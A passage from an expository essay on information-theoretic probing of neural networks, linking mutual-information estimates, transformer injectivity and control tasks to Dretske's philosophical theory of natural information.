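# Information-theoretic probing of neural networks and graded natural information

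## Probes, natural information and the question that joins them

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a labelled property of an input, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal state of a neural network whose parameters stay fixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies in natural language processing that trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors of numbers that stand for words). The models worked, but nobody could tell by looking at the vectors what the models had learned about language, and researchers used probes mainly to find out. When a probe succeeds, researchers tend to report that the network "encodes" the property, or that a layer "contains information" about it.

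Philosophers have argued over the same words in their work on natural information, which is the information that one state carries about another through a real regularity, without anyone intending it. Smoke carries information about fire in this way. Research on probing and the philosophical work both borrow their mathematics from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, and both have the same difficulty with it. The mathematics gives an amount of information in bits, whereas a statement such as "this smoke means fire" states a particular fact.

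### How a probing experiment runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She collects sentences and labels each subject as singular or plural. She then runs the sentences through the model and records an activation for each, which is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer and position, such as the subject noun in the sixth layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so all the learning takes place in the probe.

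The probe takes an activation and returns a probability for each label. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix A, adds a vector b and applies the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into probabilities. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write this as softmax(Ah + b). They also train probes with one or two hidden layers, which can detect patterns that no weighted sum of the activation's entries would reveal.

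Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower its cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the true labels using its predictions. The cross-entropy for one example is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the true label. This is 0.15 bits if the probe gave 0.9, 1 bit if it gave 0.5, and 6.6 bits if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy most. The researcher then scores the probe on examples held out of training, since a probe can do well on its training data by memorizing it. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025), a study of questions in seven languages, uses a typical split of 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, with a separate probe for each of the network's 12 layers.

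Probe scores can be very high. On the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe chose the correct part-of-speech tag from 45 options for 97.2% of the words in held-out sentences, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3%. The procedure has changed little since. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) train linear probes for twelve properties at every layer of two models from the open-source Pythia family, at 19 points in the models' training, and also score them on held-out data.

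In Belinkov's formal statement, a probe's score depends on the network, the data that trained the network, the probe and the labelled probing data. It also depends, sometimes heavily, on how the property is defined. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, linear probes on the fourth of the network's seven layers reached 99%.

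How to interpret a good probing score is less obvious than how to get one. Belinkov finds that some papers take it as a sign of the quality of the activations, or of how readable or extractable the information in them is, often without defining these terms. The most cautious interpretation is decodability, meaning that some specified decoder can predict the property from the activation.

### Natural information and Dretske's condition

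In 1957 the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural meaning from the meaning of words. Smoke in a forest naturally means fire. As Adams points out in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, the word "smoke" means smoke and does not indicate fire. Natural information also needs no interpreter, since fingerprints on a gun can carry information about who pulled the trigger before anyone lifts them.

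Fred Dretske gave the idea an exact form in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983) restates the condition in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*: a signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone. Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if, given that reading, there must be some. Information in this sense is therefore never false. Dretske also requires the dependence to be lawful, so if two telephones ring at the same moments by coincidence, the ringing of one carries no information about the other.

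Dretske had three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could give probability 0.91 to "s is F" and 0.91 to "s is G", and so carry both pieces of information, yet not carry the information that s is F and G, because the probability of the conjunction may be below 0.9. Second, information might not pass along a chain. If C makes B probable to degree 0.91 and B does the same for A, C may still leave A below the threshold. This violates what Dretske calls the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy carries the information of the original. Third, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to credit that person with the information that it is. He answers the objection that no real signal is so reliable by saying that any talk of information holds some things fixed. The spring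 in a gauge could break, but it belongs to the "channel conditions", the stable background against which one asks what the pointer's position depends on, and possible failures in that background do not count.

Many of Dretske's readers thought his requirement too strict. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the précis, pointed out that real particle counters always miss some particles and register some that are not there. He thought it would be absurd to conclude that such experiments convey no information. The broken chains did not trouble him, since real copies do degrade. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the Stringency Problem and argues that channel conditions do not remove it. Even when a doorbell's wiring works, children who ring it and run away make the ring an imperfect sign of a visitor. *What has Natural Information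 to do with Intentional Representation?* (2001) makes a similar point about animals, arguing that Dretske's strict kind of information could not meet most of their needs for knowledge. Theories of mind raise a different problem, that if a brain state can represent a fact only when the fact obtains, it can never misrepresent. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, count this as one of two deep problems that led Dretske's approach to lose support. Graded accounts therefore require only a probabilistic dependence and let natural information come in degrees, but they differ on which dependence they require. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, separates how often B accompanies A from whether A makes B more probable. If B occurs 20% of the time with A and 20% of the time without it, B accompanies A fairly often,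 but A does not make B any more probable.

### Entropy and mutual information on one example

Consider a network with a single unit that is either active or inactive when the network reads the subject of a sentence. Subjects are plural with probability 0.1. The unit is active for 90% of plural subjects and for 10% of singular ones. In 1,000 sentences the expected counts are these:

| | Plural subject | Singular subject | Total |
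|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit active | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Unit inactive | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The figures are fictitious, but real models have similar features. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) find "plural noun" and "plural subject" features in Pythia-70M, the smallest model they study. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a short list of active features, because single units in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things.

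Of the 180 sentences in which the unit is active, 90 have plural subjects, so the probability of a plural subject rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the unit is active. The unit is active for nine in ten sentences with plural subjects, but singular subjects are so much more common that the small fraction for which it is active also comes to 90 sentences.

Entropy measures the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values. For number it comes to

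H(number) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469 bits.

An even split between singular and plural would give one full bit of uncertainty. Here the uncertainty is lower, because guessing "singular" is usually right.

Mutual information is the average reduction in this uncertainty from learning the state of the unit. When the unit is active the split is even and the remaining entropy is 1 bit. When it is inactive only 10 of 820 subjects are plural, a probability of about 0.012, and the remaining entropy is about 0.095 bits. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the conditional entropy:

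H(number given unit) ≈ 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095 ≈ 0.258 bits.

The mutual information is the difference, 0.469 − 0.258 ≈ 0.21 bits. This is an average, so it doesn't show how much the unit's two states differ. When the unit is active, uncertainty about number is higher than it was at the start. Mutual information is also symmetric, so number carries 0.21 bits about the unit.

Accuracy would not have revealed this dependence. Always guessing "singular" is right 900 times in 1,000. Guessing "plural" whenever the unit is active gains 90 plural subjects but loses 90 singular ones, so it is also right 900 times. The unit does improve the probability estimates, and cross-entropy measures that improvement. A probe that assigns a plural probability of 0.5 when the unit is active and 0.012 when it is inactive has a cross-entropy of 0.258 bits, equal to the conditional entropy. If an overconfident probe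 assigns 0.9 when the unit is active instead, its cross-entropy rises to about 0.39 bits. No probe that uses only the unit can have a true cross-entropy below 0.258 bits, so a probe's cross-entropy yields a lower bound on the mutual information.

Dretske's condition requires a probability of 1, and the unit does not meet it in either state. When the unit is active, the probability that the subject is plural is 0.5, and when it is inactive, the probability that the subject is singular is about 0.988. Appealing to channel conditions does not change this result. A frozen network is a very stable channel, and the 90 singular subjects that activate the unit, like the children at the doorbell, do so while every weight works normally. The signal therefore has 0.21 bits of mutual information but, on Dretske's account, carries neither the information that the subject is plural nor the information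 that it is singular. On Scarantino's graded account, a signal carries information about a fact whenever it changes the probability of that fact, however uncertain the fact remains. The active unit therefore does carry information about the subject being plural, because it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

### What "the layer encodes number" can mean

A researcher who writes that a layer encodes number may be making any of three claims, and the unit example already pulls them apart.

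The weakest claim is that the activation depends statistically on number, meaning that over some population of sentences, learning the activation changes the probabilities of singular and plural. This is equivalent to mutual information above zero and involves no decoder. The amount of information depends on the population. If plural subjects had made up half the sentences, the same unit with the same error rates would have carried about 0.53 bits. A dependence in one collection of sentences also does not establish the lawful connection that Dretske requires, because it could be an accident of that collection.

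One can also mean that a given decoder can extract number from the activation. This is a claim about decodability, so it has to name the decoder. The Othello network shows that decodability can differ greatly from dependence. Linear probes for colour score poorly, but this is no evidence that the activations lack the colours, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white". The colours may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Hewitt and Liang raise the opposite worry. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it, and the probe's success may then owe more to the probe than to the network.

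The strongest claim is that an active unit has the informational content that the subject is plural, just as a fuel gauge near zero has the content that the tank is almost empty. Measuring how much information the unit carries cannot settle whether it has that content. Dretske observes that one can average the amounts of information in several messages, but not their contents, such as the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. Likewise, the figure of 0.21 bits describes the unit and grammatical number as variables, and does not establish what an active unit conveys about a particular sentence.

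Content also has to be selective. Artiga and Sebastián note that activity in a light-sensitive cell of the eye raises the probability that photons are striking the retina, but also that it is sunny and that the shops are open. If a theory counted every such fact as content, the cell's content would be indeterminate. Similarly, a unit that is active more often for plural subjects will probably also be active more often for nouns that end in "s" and sentences with the verb "are". Content must also allow for error. If an active unit means that the subject is plural, it misrepresents the subject in 90 of the 180 sentences that activate it. Dependence and decodability allow a probe to be wrong about a sentence, but they describe only the unit's statistics, so they can't count the unit itself as wrong.

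None of the three claims implies that the rest of the network uses the activation to choose a verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that some features of plural nouns have no effect on that choice. Since the first probing studies, researchers have scored probes by the mutual information they reveal, by comparison with tasks that have random labels, by the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, and by the information that a restricted set of decoders can use. Each measure quantifies the relation between activations and a property. The question for each is whether a high value supports a claim of dependence, decodability or content.

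## Mutual information between activations and a property

Mutual information is easy to compute for a single unit with two states, because a small table holds every probability. A real activation has hundreds or thousands of entries, and almost every sentence yields a vector that appears nowhere else in the data, so nobody can fill in such a table by counting. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing means estimating this mutual information, using the probe's cross-entropy. They also proved that this mutual information is the same for every network that never gives two sentences the same activations.

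### From a probe's loss to a lower bound

Let T be the property, such as part of speech, and R the activation. Write p(t | r) for the true probability of label t given activation r, and q(t | r) for the probability that the probe assigns. The probe's cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over labels and activations drawn from the true distribution. Multiplying and dividing by p(t | r) inside the logarithm splits each term in two:

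−log₂ q(t | r) = −log₂ p(t | r) + log₂ [p(t | r) / q(t | r)].

The first part averages to H(T | R), the uncertainty about the property that remains for someone who has the activation and knows the true probabilities. The second part averages to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which counts the extra bits that the probe's wrong probabilities cost. So

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL.

KL cannot be negative. For every positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, so the average of ln(q/p) under p is at most the sum of p(q/p − 1). That sum is the total of the q's minus the total of the p's, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The average of ln(p/q) is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are the true ones. It follows that the cross-entropy is never below H(T | R), and subtracting both from the entropy of the labels gives the bound:

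I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

The bound is lower than the mutual information by exactly the probe's KL divergence. The single unit carries 0.21 bits about number, but the overconfident probe gives a lower bound of only 0.469 − 0.39 ≈ 0.08 bits because its KL divergence is 0.13 bits.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to multilingual BERT, a 2018 language model. For English, the part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the best probe had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry an estimated 3.38 bits or more about part of speech. For Marathi, the figures were 3.17 and 0.76, which leaves 2.41 bits. But the Marathi probe had just under 3,000 training words, compared with about 203,000 for English. With so few examples, its predictions are probably further from the true probabilities, and we can't tell from the bound how much of the 0.76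 bits is KL. The Marathi test set also had only 412 words. The inequality holds for the average over the whole distribution, and the average over so few words can be lower by chance.

### Choosing the best probe

A researcher estimating mutual information should always prefer the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion against the usual advice to keep probes simple. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes with random sizes and settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They also rejected Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a high score means that the activation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. A probe can only learn an approximation to p(t | r), and if that approximation predicts the labels well, the activation carried the information.

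Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the question with the same algebra. Replacing H(T | R) by H(T) − I(T; R) gives

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL.

They argued that a low loss can come from either high mutual information or a low KL divergence, the two possibilities Hewitt and Liang had in mind.

Since KL is never negative, a loss of 0.2 bits on a property with 3.6 bits of entropy requires at least 3.4 bits of mutual information, whatever the probe has learned. Even a perfect probe cannot have a loss below H(T | R). The decomposition matters when comparing losses between layers. If probes on layers 4 and 8 have losses of 0.30 and 0.26 bits, layer 8 may carry more information, or its probe may have come closer to the true probabilities. We can't tell which, because computing KL requires those probabilities. Within a single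 layer, H(T) and I(T; R) are constant, so the probe with the lowest true cross-entropy also has the lowest KL. Zhu and Rudzicz are therefore right that cross-entropy alone cannot rank activations, but their complaint that it is insufficient for selecting a probe does not hold when the activations stay the same.

### The equal-information theorem

A frozen network is a fixed function, so each sentence S produces one sequence of activations R at a given layer. Computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else (the data-processing inequality), so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) for any property T.

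Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations, so the function from sentences to activations is injective. Each sentence can then be recovered from its activations without error, using a table that lists every sentence beside its activations. Looking up a sentence this way is a computation on R, so the inequality applies again and gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), which means the two quantities must be equal.

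The result also follows directly. If an activation r can only have come from the sentence s, then r identifies s, so p(t | r) = p(t | s) for every label t. The remaining uncertainty about the label is therefore the same whether we know r or s.

Neither proof depends on training or depth, so the equality holds at every layer that gives different sentences different activations, even in a network with random weights. Giving every sentence a different serial number would produce a code with as much mutual information about syntax as BERT's activations have. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the representations. Since the mutual information is equal across layers, differences in their probe scores can only come from KL and sampling error, which reflect how hard it is to find the right function with a given probe and amount of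 data. In Pimentel and colleagues' experiments, the best probes sometimes did worse on BERT than on plain word embeddings, even though BERT's true mutual information with the property cannot be lower. They urged the field to define "ease of extraction" but did not attempt a definition themselves.

### Whether transformers keep sentences distinct

The argument now depends on distinctness, meaning that different sentences produce different activations. Pimentel and colleagues argued that a coincidence is infinitely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This would be a proof if networks drew their activations at random, but they don't. For example, a network that added up word vectors without recording their order would give "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" the same sum, whatever its weights. One therefore has to show distinctness for the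 architecture in question.

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer updates the vector at each position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Several of a transformer's components lose information when considered alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) lists linear maps, normalization and attention among them, and observes that a transformer is not invertible over arbitrary vectors. But a language model only receives sequences of tokens, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible input vectors.

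Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that collisions almost never happen on such inputs. They consider a decoder-only transformer whose components are real-analytic functions, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. For two different prompts, let h be the squared distance between their final activations at the last token, as a function of the network's weights. Since h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that gives the prompts different activations. The weights can pass the last token's embedding through if the prompts differ there, or use an attention head that looks at the first mismatch if they differ earlier. Random initial weights therefore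 give the two prompts different activations with probability 1, and since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, this holds for all pairs at once.

After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie in that set and produce a collision is still zero. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map that can be undone locally outside a set of measure zero, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot shrink its volume to zero. Collisions require special choices, such as giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

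Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the argument to each layer separately and described its limits. Clipping the gradients, projecting the weights or training in low precision can break the step about gradient descent. Strictly speaking, a computer's finite arithmetic always breaks that step, because the theorem describes an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The theorem also doesn't cover BERT, because it is not a decoder-only model.

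### One position or the whole sequence

The equal-information theorem compares a sentence with the activations at all its positions, whereas a probe for part of speech usually receives the activation at one word. In a decoder-only transformer, that activation depends only on the text so far. "The sheep are asleep" and "The sheep is asleep" begin with the same two words, so the activation at "sheep" is identical in both, at every layer and for every setting of the weights. It therefore cannot carry the number of the subject when only the verb shows it. Given distinctness, it carries exactly the information in the words up to and including "sheep". The last token is the only position where a single activation can carry all the information in the prompt. Von Strauss states results for that position, as do Nikolaou and colleagues.

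At a single position, there is also one difference in information between layers. Before the first attention layer, the vector at the last token depends only on that token and perhaps its position, so all prompts of the same length that end in the same token produce the same vector there. The first attention layer adds information about the earlier tokens. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the layer also takes the vectors at all earlier positions as input. By the theorem, there are no differences after that layer.

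### Finite precision

Computers store each entry of an activation in a limited number of bits, so if prompts can be long enough, some different prompts must produce the same activation. The last-token activation of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits each, it can take at most 2^65536 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token adds about 17 bits to the number of bits needed to distinguish all possible prompts, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than activations. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses similar counting to prove that a transformer of finite precision can reach only finitely many distinct sequences from prompts of a given length.

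Almost all of those possible prompts are gibberish, so the count doesn't show whether ordinary texts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and program code, and compared the last-token activations of all roughly five billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each by every token in the vocabulary, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again without finding a collision. They also found none after reducing the precision of the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Von Strauss instead reduced the precision of the activations in Llama and Qwen models. He found no identical activations at 8 bits but some at 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers.

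Distinct activations can still be very close. Among the prompts Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B lay 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 at the last (elsewhere the paper gives 1.274 for the last layer). For comparison, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that running the same text through TinyLlama, a smaller model, in two different 16-bit number formats shifts the activations by 0.002 at the start of the network and 0.92 at the end. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that changing the number format shifts a prompt's activations by about the distance between the closest pair of prompts.

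Some texts have activations that are even closer together. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that if information about position fades with distance, repeating the last token of a sequence changes the last-token activation by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer. In Google's Gemma 7B, the activations for two rows of ones, one a digit longer than the other, became nearly indistinguishable at machine precision after about 50 digits. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, because the activations can be arbitrarily close and still differ as real numbers, but a computer eventually rounds them to the same value. A random sample of web pages contains few such rows, which may be why the collision searches missed them.

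A few collisions lose little information. The loss is H(T | R) − H(T | S), and only activations shared by several sentences contribute to it. Each of these adds at most log₂ k bits, weighted by its probability, where k is the number of possible labels. If one sentence in a thousand shares its activations with another, the loss for singular against plural is at most 0.001 bits, and it is zero if the colliding sentences have the same label. The equality therefore very nearly holds for real transformers on ordinary text, even though the theorem's assumption is strictly false. A property such as the exact length of a row of ones is an exception, because the colliding inputs have different labels.

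### Recovering the input

Recent papers use "invertible" to mean either that an inverse function exists, which injectivity guarantees, or that someone can find it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, takes injectivity to show that the recovery problem has a single right answer and treats computing that answer efficiently as the hard part. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inversion function in practice.

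Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of a layer. It starts at the first position, runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token and moves to the next position. It needs at most as many trials per position as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and it uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a separate network to invert the activations in one go, and it reproduced 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly.

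Both methods use the whole sequence of activations. Recovering the prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Picking the prompt out of a list is much easier. Bell took one last-token activation from the middle of Mistral-7B and added enough noise to make the model's next-token predictions badly wrong. With ordinary kinds of noise, the nearest of 500 candidates was still the correct prompt 93–95% of the time.

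Other architectures keep less information. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of the variance in each layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from that layer's output in nine image-recognition networks. In seven of them, the share fell from about 100% in the first layer that combines neighbouring pixels or features to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer. The networks lose some information because they set negative values to zero and squeeze wide inputs into fewer channels. The decoder's limits also explain some of the drop, since wider decoders recovered more from layers with a bottleneck. A poor reconstruction, like a poor probe score, therefore gives only a lower limit on the information in the activations.

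### Amount against content

In Dretske's division between the amount of information and its content, mutual information is an amount, averaged over all the signals that might occur.

A unit with less mutual information with a property can carry content about it that a unit with more lacks. The earlier unit has 0.21 bits of mutual information with grammatical number, but neither of its states meets Dretske's condition. A hypothetical second unit is active for half of all plural subjects and never for singular ones. If a tenth of subjects are plural, its mutual information with number is about 0.19 bits. Yet when it is active the subject must be plural, so on Dretske's account its activity carries the information that the subject is plural, provided the connection is lawful.

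This second unit also shows that content has a direction, since its activity guarantees a plural subject but a plural subject makes it active only half the time. Mutual information is 0.19 bits in both directions. Rewiring the unit to be active exactly when it used to be inactive doesn't change this amount either, even though inactivity then guarantees a plural subject. Any reversible recoding of the activations preserves mutual information, which is why the equal-information theorem holds.

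Dretske's condition, which concerns the content of information, doesn't distinguish the layers any better than the amount of information does. If an activation can only have come from one sentence, then everything the sentence settles has probability 1 given that activation. The activation therefore carries the information that the subject is plural, that the fourth word is "near" and that the sentence has eleven words. The connection is lawful because the fixed weights enforce it. Every layer with distinct activations meets the condition equally well, even in an untrained network. The requirement of certainty looked too strict for a single unit, but it excludes almost nothing when the signal is a whole activation.

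### Analog and digital form

Dretske's distinction between digital and analog information also seems well suited to this problem. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. A photograph of a cup carries the information that the cup contains coffee in analog form, because it also shows how much coffee there is and the colour of the cup. The statement "there is coffee in the cup" carries that information in digital form. Converting analog to digital form discards information, and Dretske sees this loss as essential to classification, because a system that preserves every difference between two things has not yet treated them as the same kind of thing.

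The distinction makes no difference for whole activations. If a layer's last-token activation identifies the prompt, it carries the subject's number in analog form, together with every other detail of the prompt. This applies to the last layer as much as to the first attention layer, so by Dretske's standard none of these activations classifies the subject as plural. He requires the other details to be lost, which happens when the model picks a single next token, such as "are" rather than "is". Nikolaou and colleagues describe earlier work that trained networks to reconstruct text approximately from the full list of next-token probabilities, so even that list retains much of the prompt.

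Layers can differ in whether a part of their activations carries a property in digital form. Suppose that in layer 8 the component along one direction takes one value for plural subjects and another for singular ones, and that no direction in layer 2 behaves like this. Layer 8 then has a direction that carries number in digital form, and layer 2 does not. Researchers hope to find differences like this between layers, but this one exists only because the comparison was limited to single directions. A perfect probe on layer 2 is also a function of that layer's activations, and its output carries number in digital form. If every function of the activations counts as a part, each layer has a digital carrier for every property that its activations determine, and the difference disappears.

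Dretske's distinction can therefore describe the difference between layers, but only with a restriction on the admissible functions, which the distinction does not supply. Pimentel and colleagues mention a possible source for this restriction when they write that the advantage of simple probes is that they may show whether information has a structure that downstream consumers of the activations can easily exploit. Image networks show why such a restriction seems worthwhile. Spiridonov and colleagues describe an early probing study in which a linear classifier could identify what an image showed better the deeper the layer, although the layers cannot add information about what it showed.

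### The "true distribution"

All these quantities depend on the probabilities p. Pimentel and colleagues assume that there is a true distribution over labels, sentences and positions in the sentence, and that a human-labelled corpus is a sample from it. A theory of natural information needs more than this assumption, because natural information requires no interpreter and so its probabilities must be objective.

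The sentence and the position determine the network's activation, so any uncertainty in p comes from which sentences people write and which labels those sentences get.

Sentence frequencies are objective once the population of sentences is specified, but probing papers seldom specify it beyond naming the corpus. Mutual information depends on this population, so a value in bits describes a network together with a body of text.

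The sentence and the annotation guidelines determine the part of speech of most words. If they did so for every word, H(T | S) would be zero and the mutual information would equal the entropy of the labels. The theorem would then imply that BERT's English activations carry 3.61 bits about part of speech, a number that depends on the tag set and the corpus but not on BERT. The English tag set had 16 labels, which limits the entropy to 4 bits. Hewitt and Liang's 45 tags would allow up to 5.5 bits.

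Some sentences don't determine a word's label. In "I saw her duck", "duck" may be a noun or a verb. The probability that it is a noun could be how often people who write this sentence mean the bird, or the share of trained annotators who would tag the word as a noun. Both are objective frequencies, but they can differ, and a corpus with one tag per word doesn't record either of them.

On either reading, the link between a text and its labels depends on the conventions of the language and of the annotation scheme. Speakers and annotators maintain these conventions, so the link is not a coincidence. An account that requires only probabilistic dependence within a population can accept it as natural information, while Dretske would have to count the conventions among the channel conditions. In both cases, the bits that a probe recovers are strictly information about how annotators label such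 text, and about grammar only as far as the labels follow it. If p is the researcher's degree of belief, the calculation is the same, but the result measures how much the researcher would expect to learn, which is not natural information.

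## Control tasks and description length

Layers that keep sentences distinct all have the same mutual information with a given property, so differences in probe scores reflect how much each layer leaves for the probe to learn. A probe's high accuracy may therefore come mostly from its own training. Suppose a layer's activations only identified each word. A large probe could still learn from labelled examples that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, and it would tag new text about as well as a dictionary. Researchers have tried to separate the probe's contribution from the network's by giving the probe labels that the network cannot have learned, probing untrained networks, and counting the bits needed to describe the labels and the probe together.

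### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang built their control task from the same text and the same 45 tags as the real task. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, called a word type, they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely. Every occurrence of the word has that tag, whatever the sentence. If they drew the adverb tag for "dog", it counts as an adverb everywhere. The network cannot have learned these pairings, because the researchers invented them. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word from the activation and memorizing its tag, which works on held-out sentences as long as their words also occurred in the probe's training data.

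Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer the results, in percent, were these:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The three probes have nearly equal accuracy on the real tags, but those with hidden layers can also memorize an arbitrary tag for most words. Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes that are both accurate and selective. Shrinking the single hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

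Selectivity fell below zero on a harder task, in which the probe had to find each word's head, the word on which it depends grammatically. In the matching control task, each word type always pointed to either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

### Whether memorization should count against a probe

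Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is not much like language. It gives each word a single tag, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution is also a pure memorizer with no learned parameters, which looks up the tag that a word had in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 3% of the test words are new and 85% of those have some other tag, the memorizer scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.85 ≈ 97.4%. Since the control task rewards memorization, maximizing selectivity means picking a probe that is bad at memorizing. They question this goal because memorization is part of linguistic competence, as in learning words.

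The best reply is that probing is meant to measure the network's competence. A child who memorizes that "dog" is a noun knows something about English, but when a probe memorizes it from labelled examples, the network's competence hasn't changed. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Mutual information doesn't depend on whether the network or the probe did the learning, but the distinction matters when we ask how much the probe has to learn for itself.

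This reply justifies asking about the probe's memory, but selectivity is a rough way to measure it. Accuracy on random tags shows what a probe could memorize, but the probe may not have relied on memorization to learn the real tags. That accuracy also depends on the activations as well as the probe. The published accuracies and selectivities imply that the same linear probe gets about 71% of random tags right on ELMo's first layer and 65% on its second. The first layer therefore has lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), despite slightly higher accuracy on the real tags (97.2% against 96.6%). Hewitt and Liang take this difference to suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it. If so, selectivity measures a property of the layer as well as of the probe.

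*Probing via Prompting* (2022) turns the probing task into a prompt for the language model itself. Its method got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, its selectivity, the method would rank as the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on a control task.

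Word identity is also good evidence about part of speech. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model needs a property by erasing it from the activations. Erasing whatever a control probe relies on removes the differences between words, and therefore much of the information about part of speech, so the paper uses other controls.

### Choosing the shortcut to exclude

Hewitt and Liang's control task addresses one shortcut, from a word to its usual tag, but other probing tasks have different shortcuts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses no control task because its training and test sets share no words, so memorizing the training words would not help a probe on the test set. The paper concludes that its results reflect information already in the activations. This conclusion also depends on keeping the probes very simple,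 because a probe could still learn a general rule for computing counts from simpler features.

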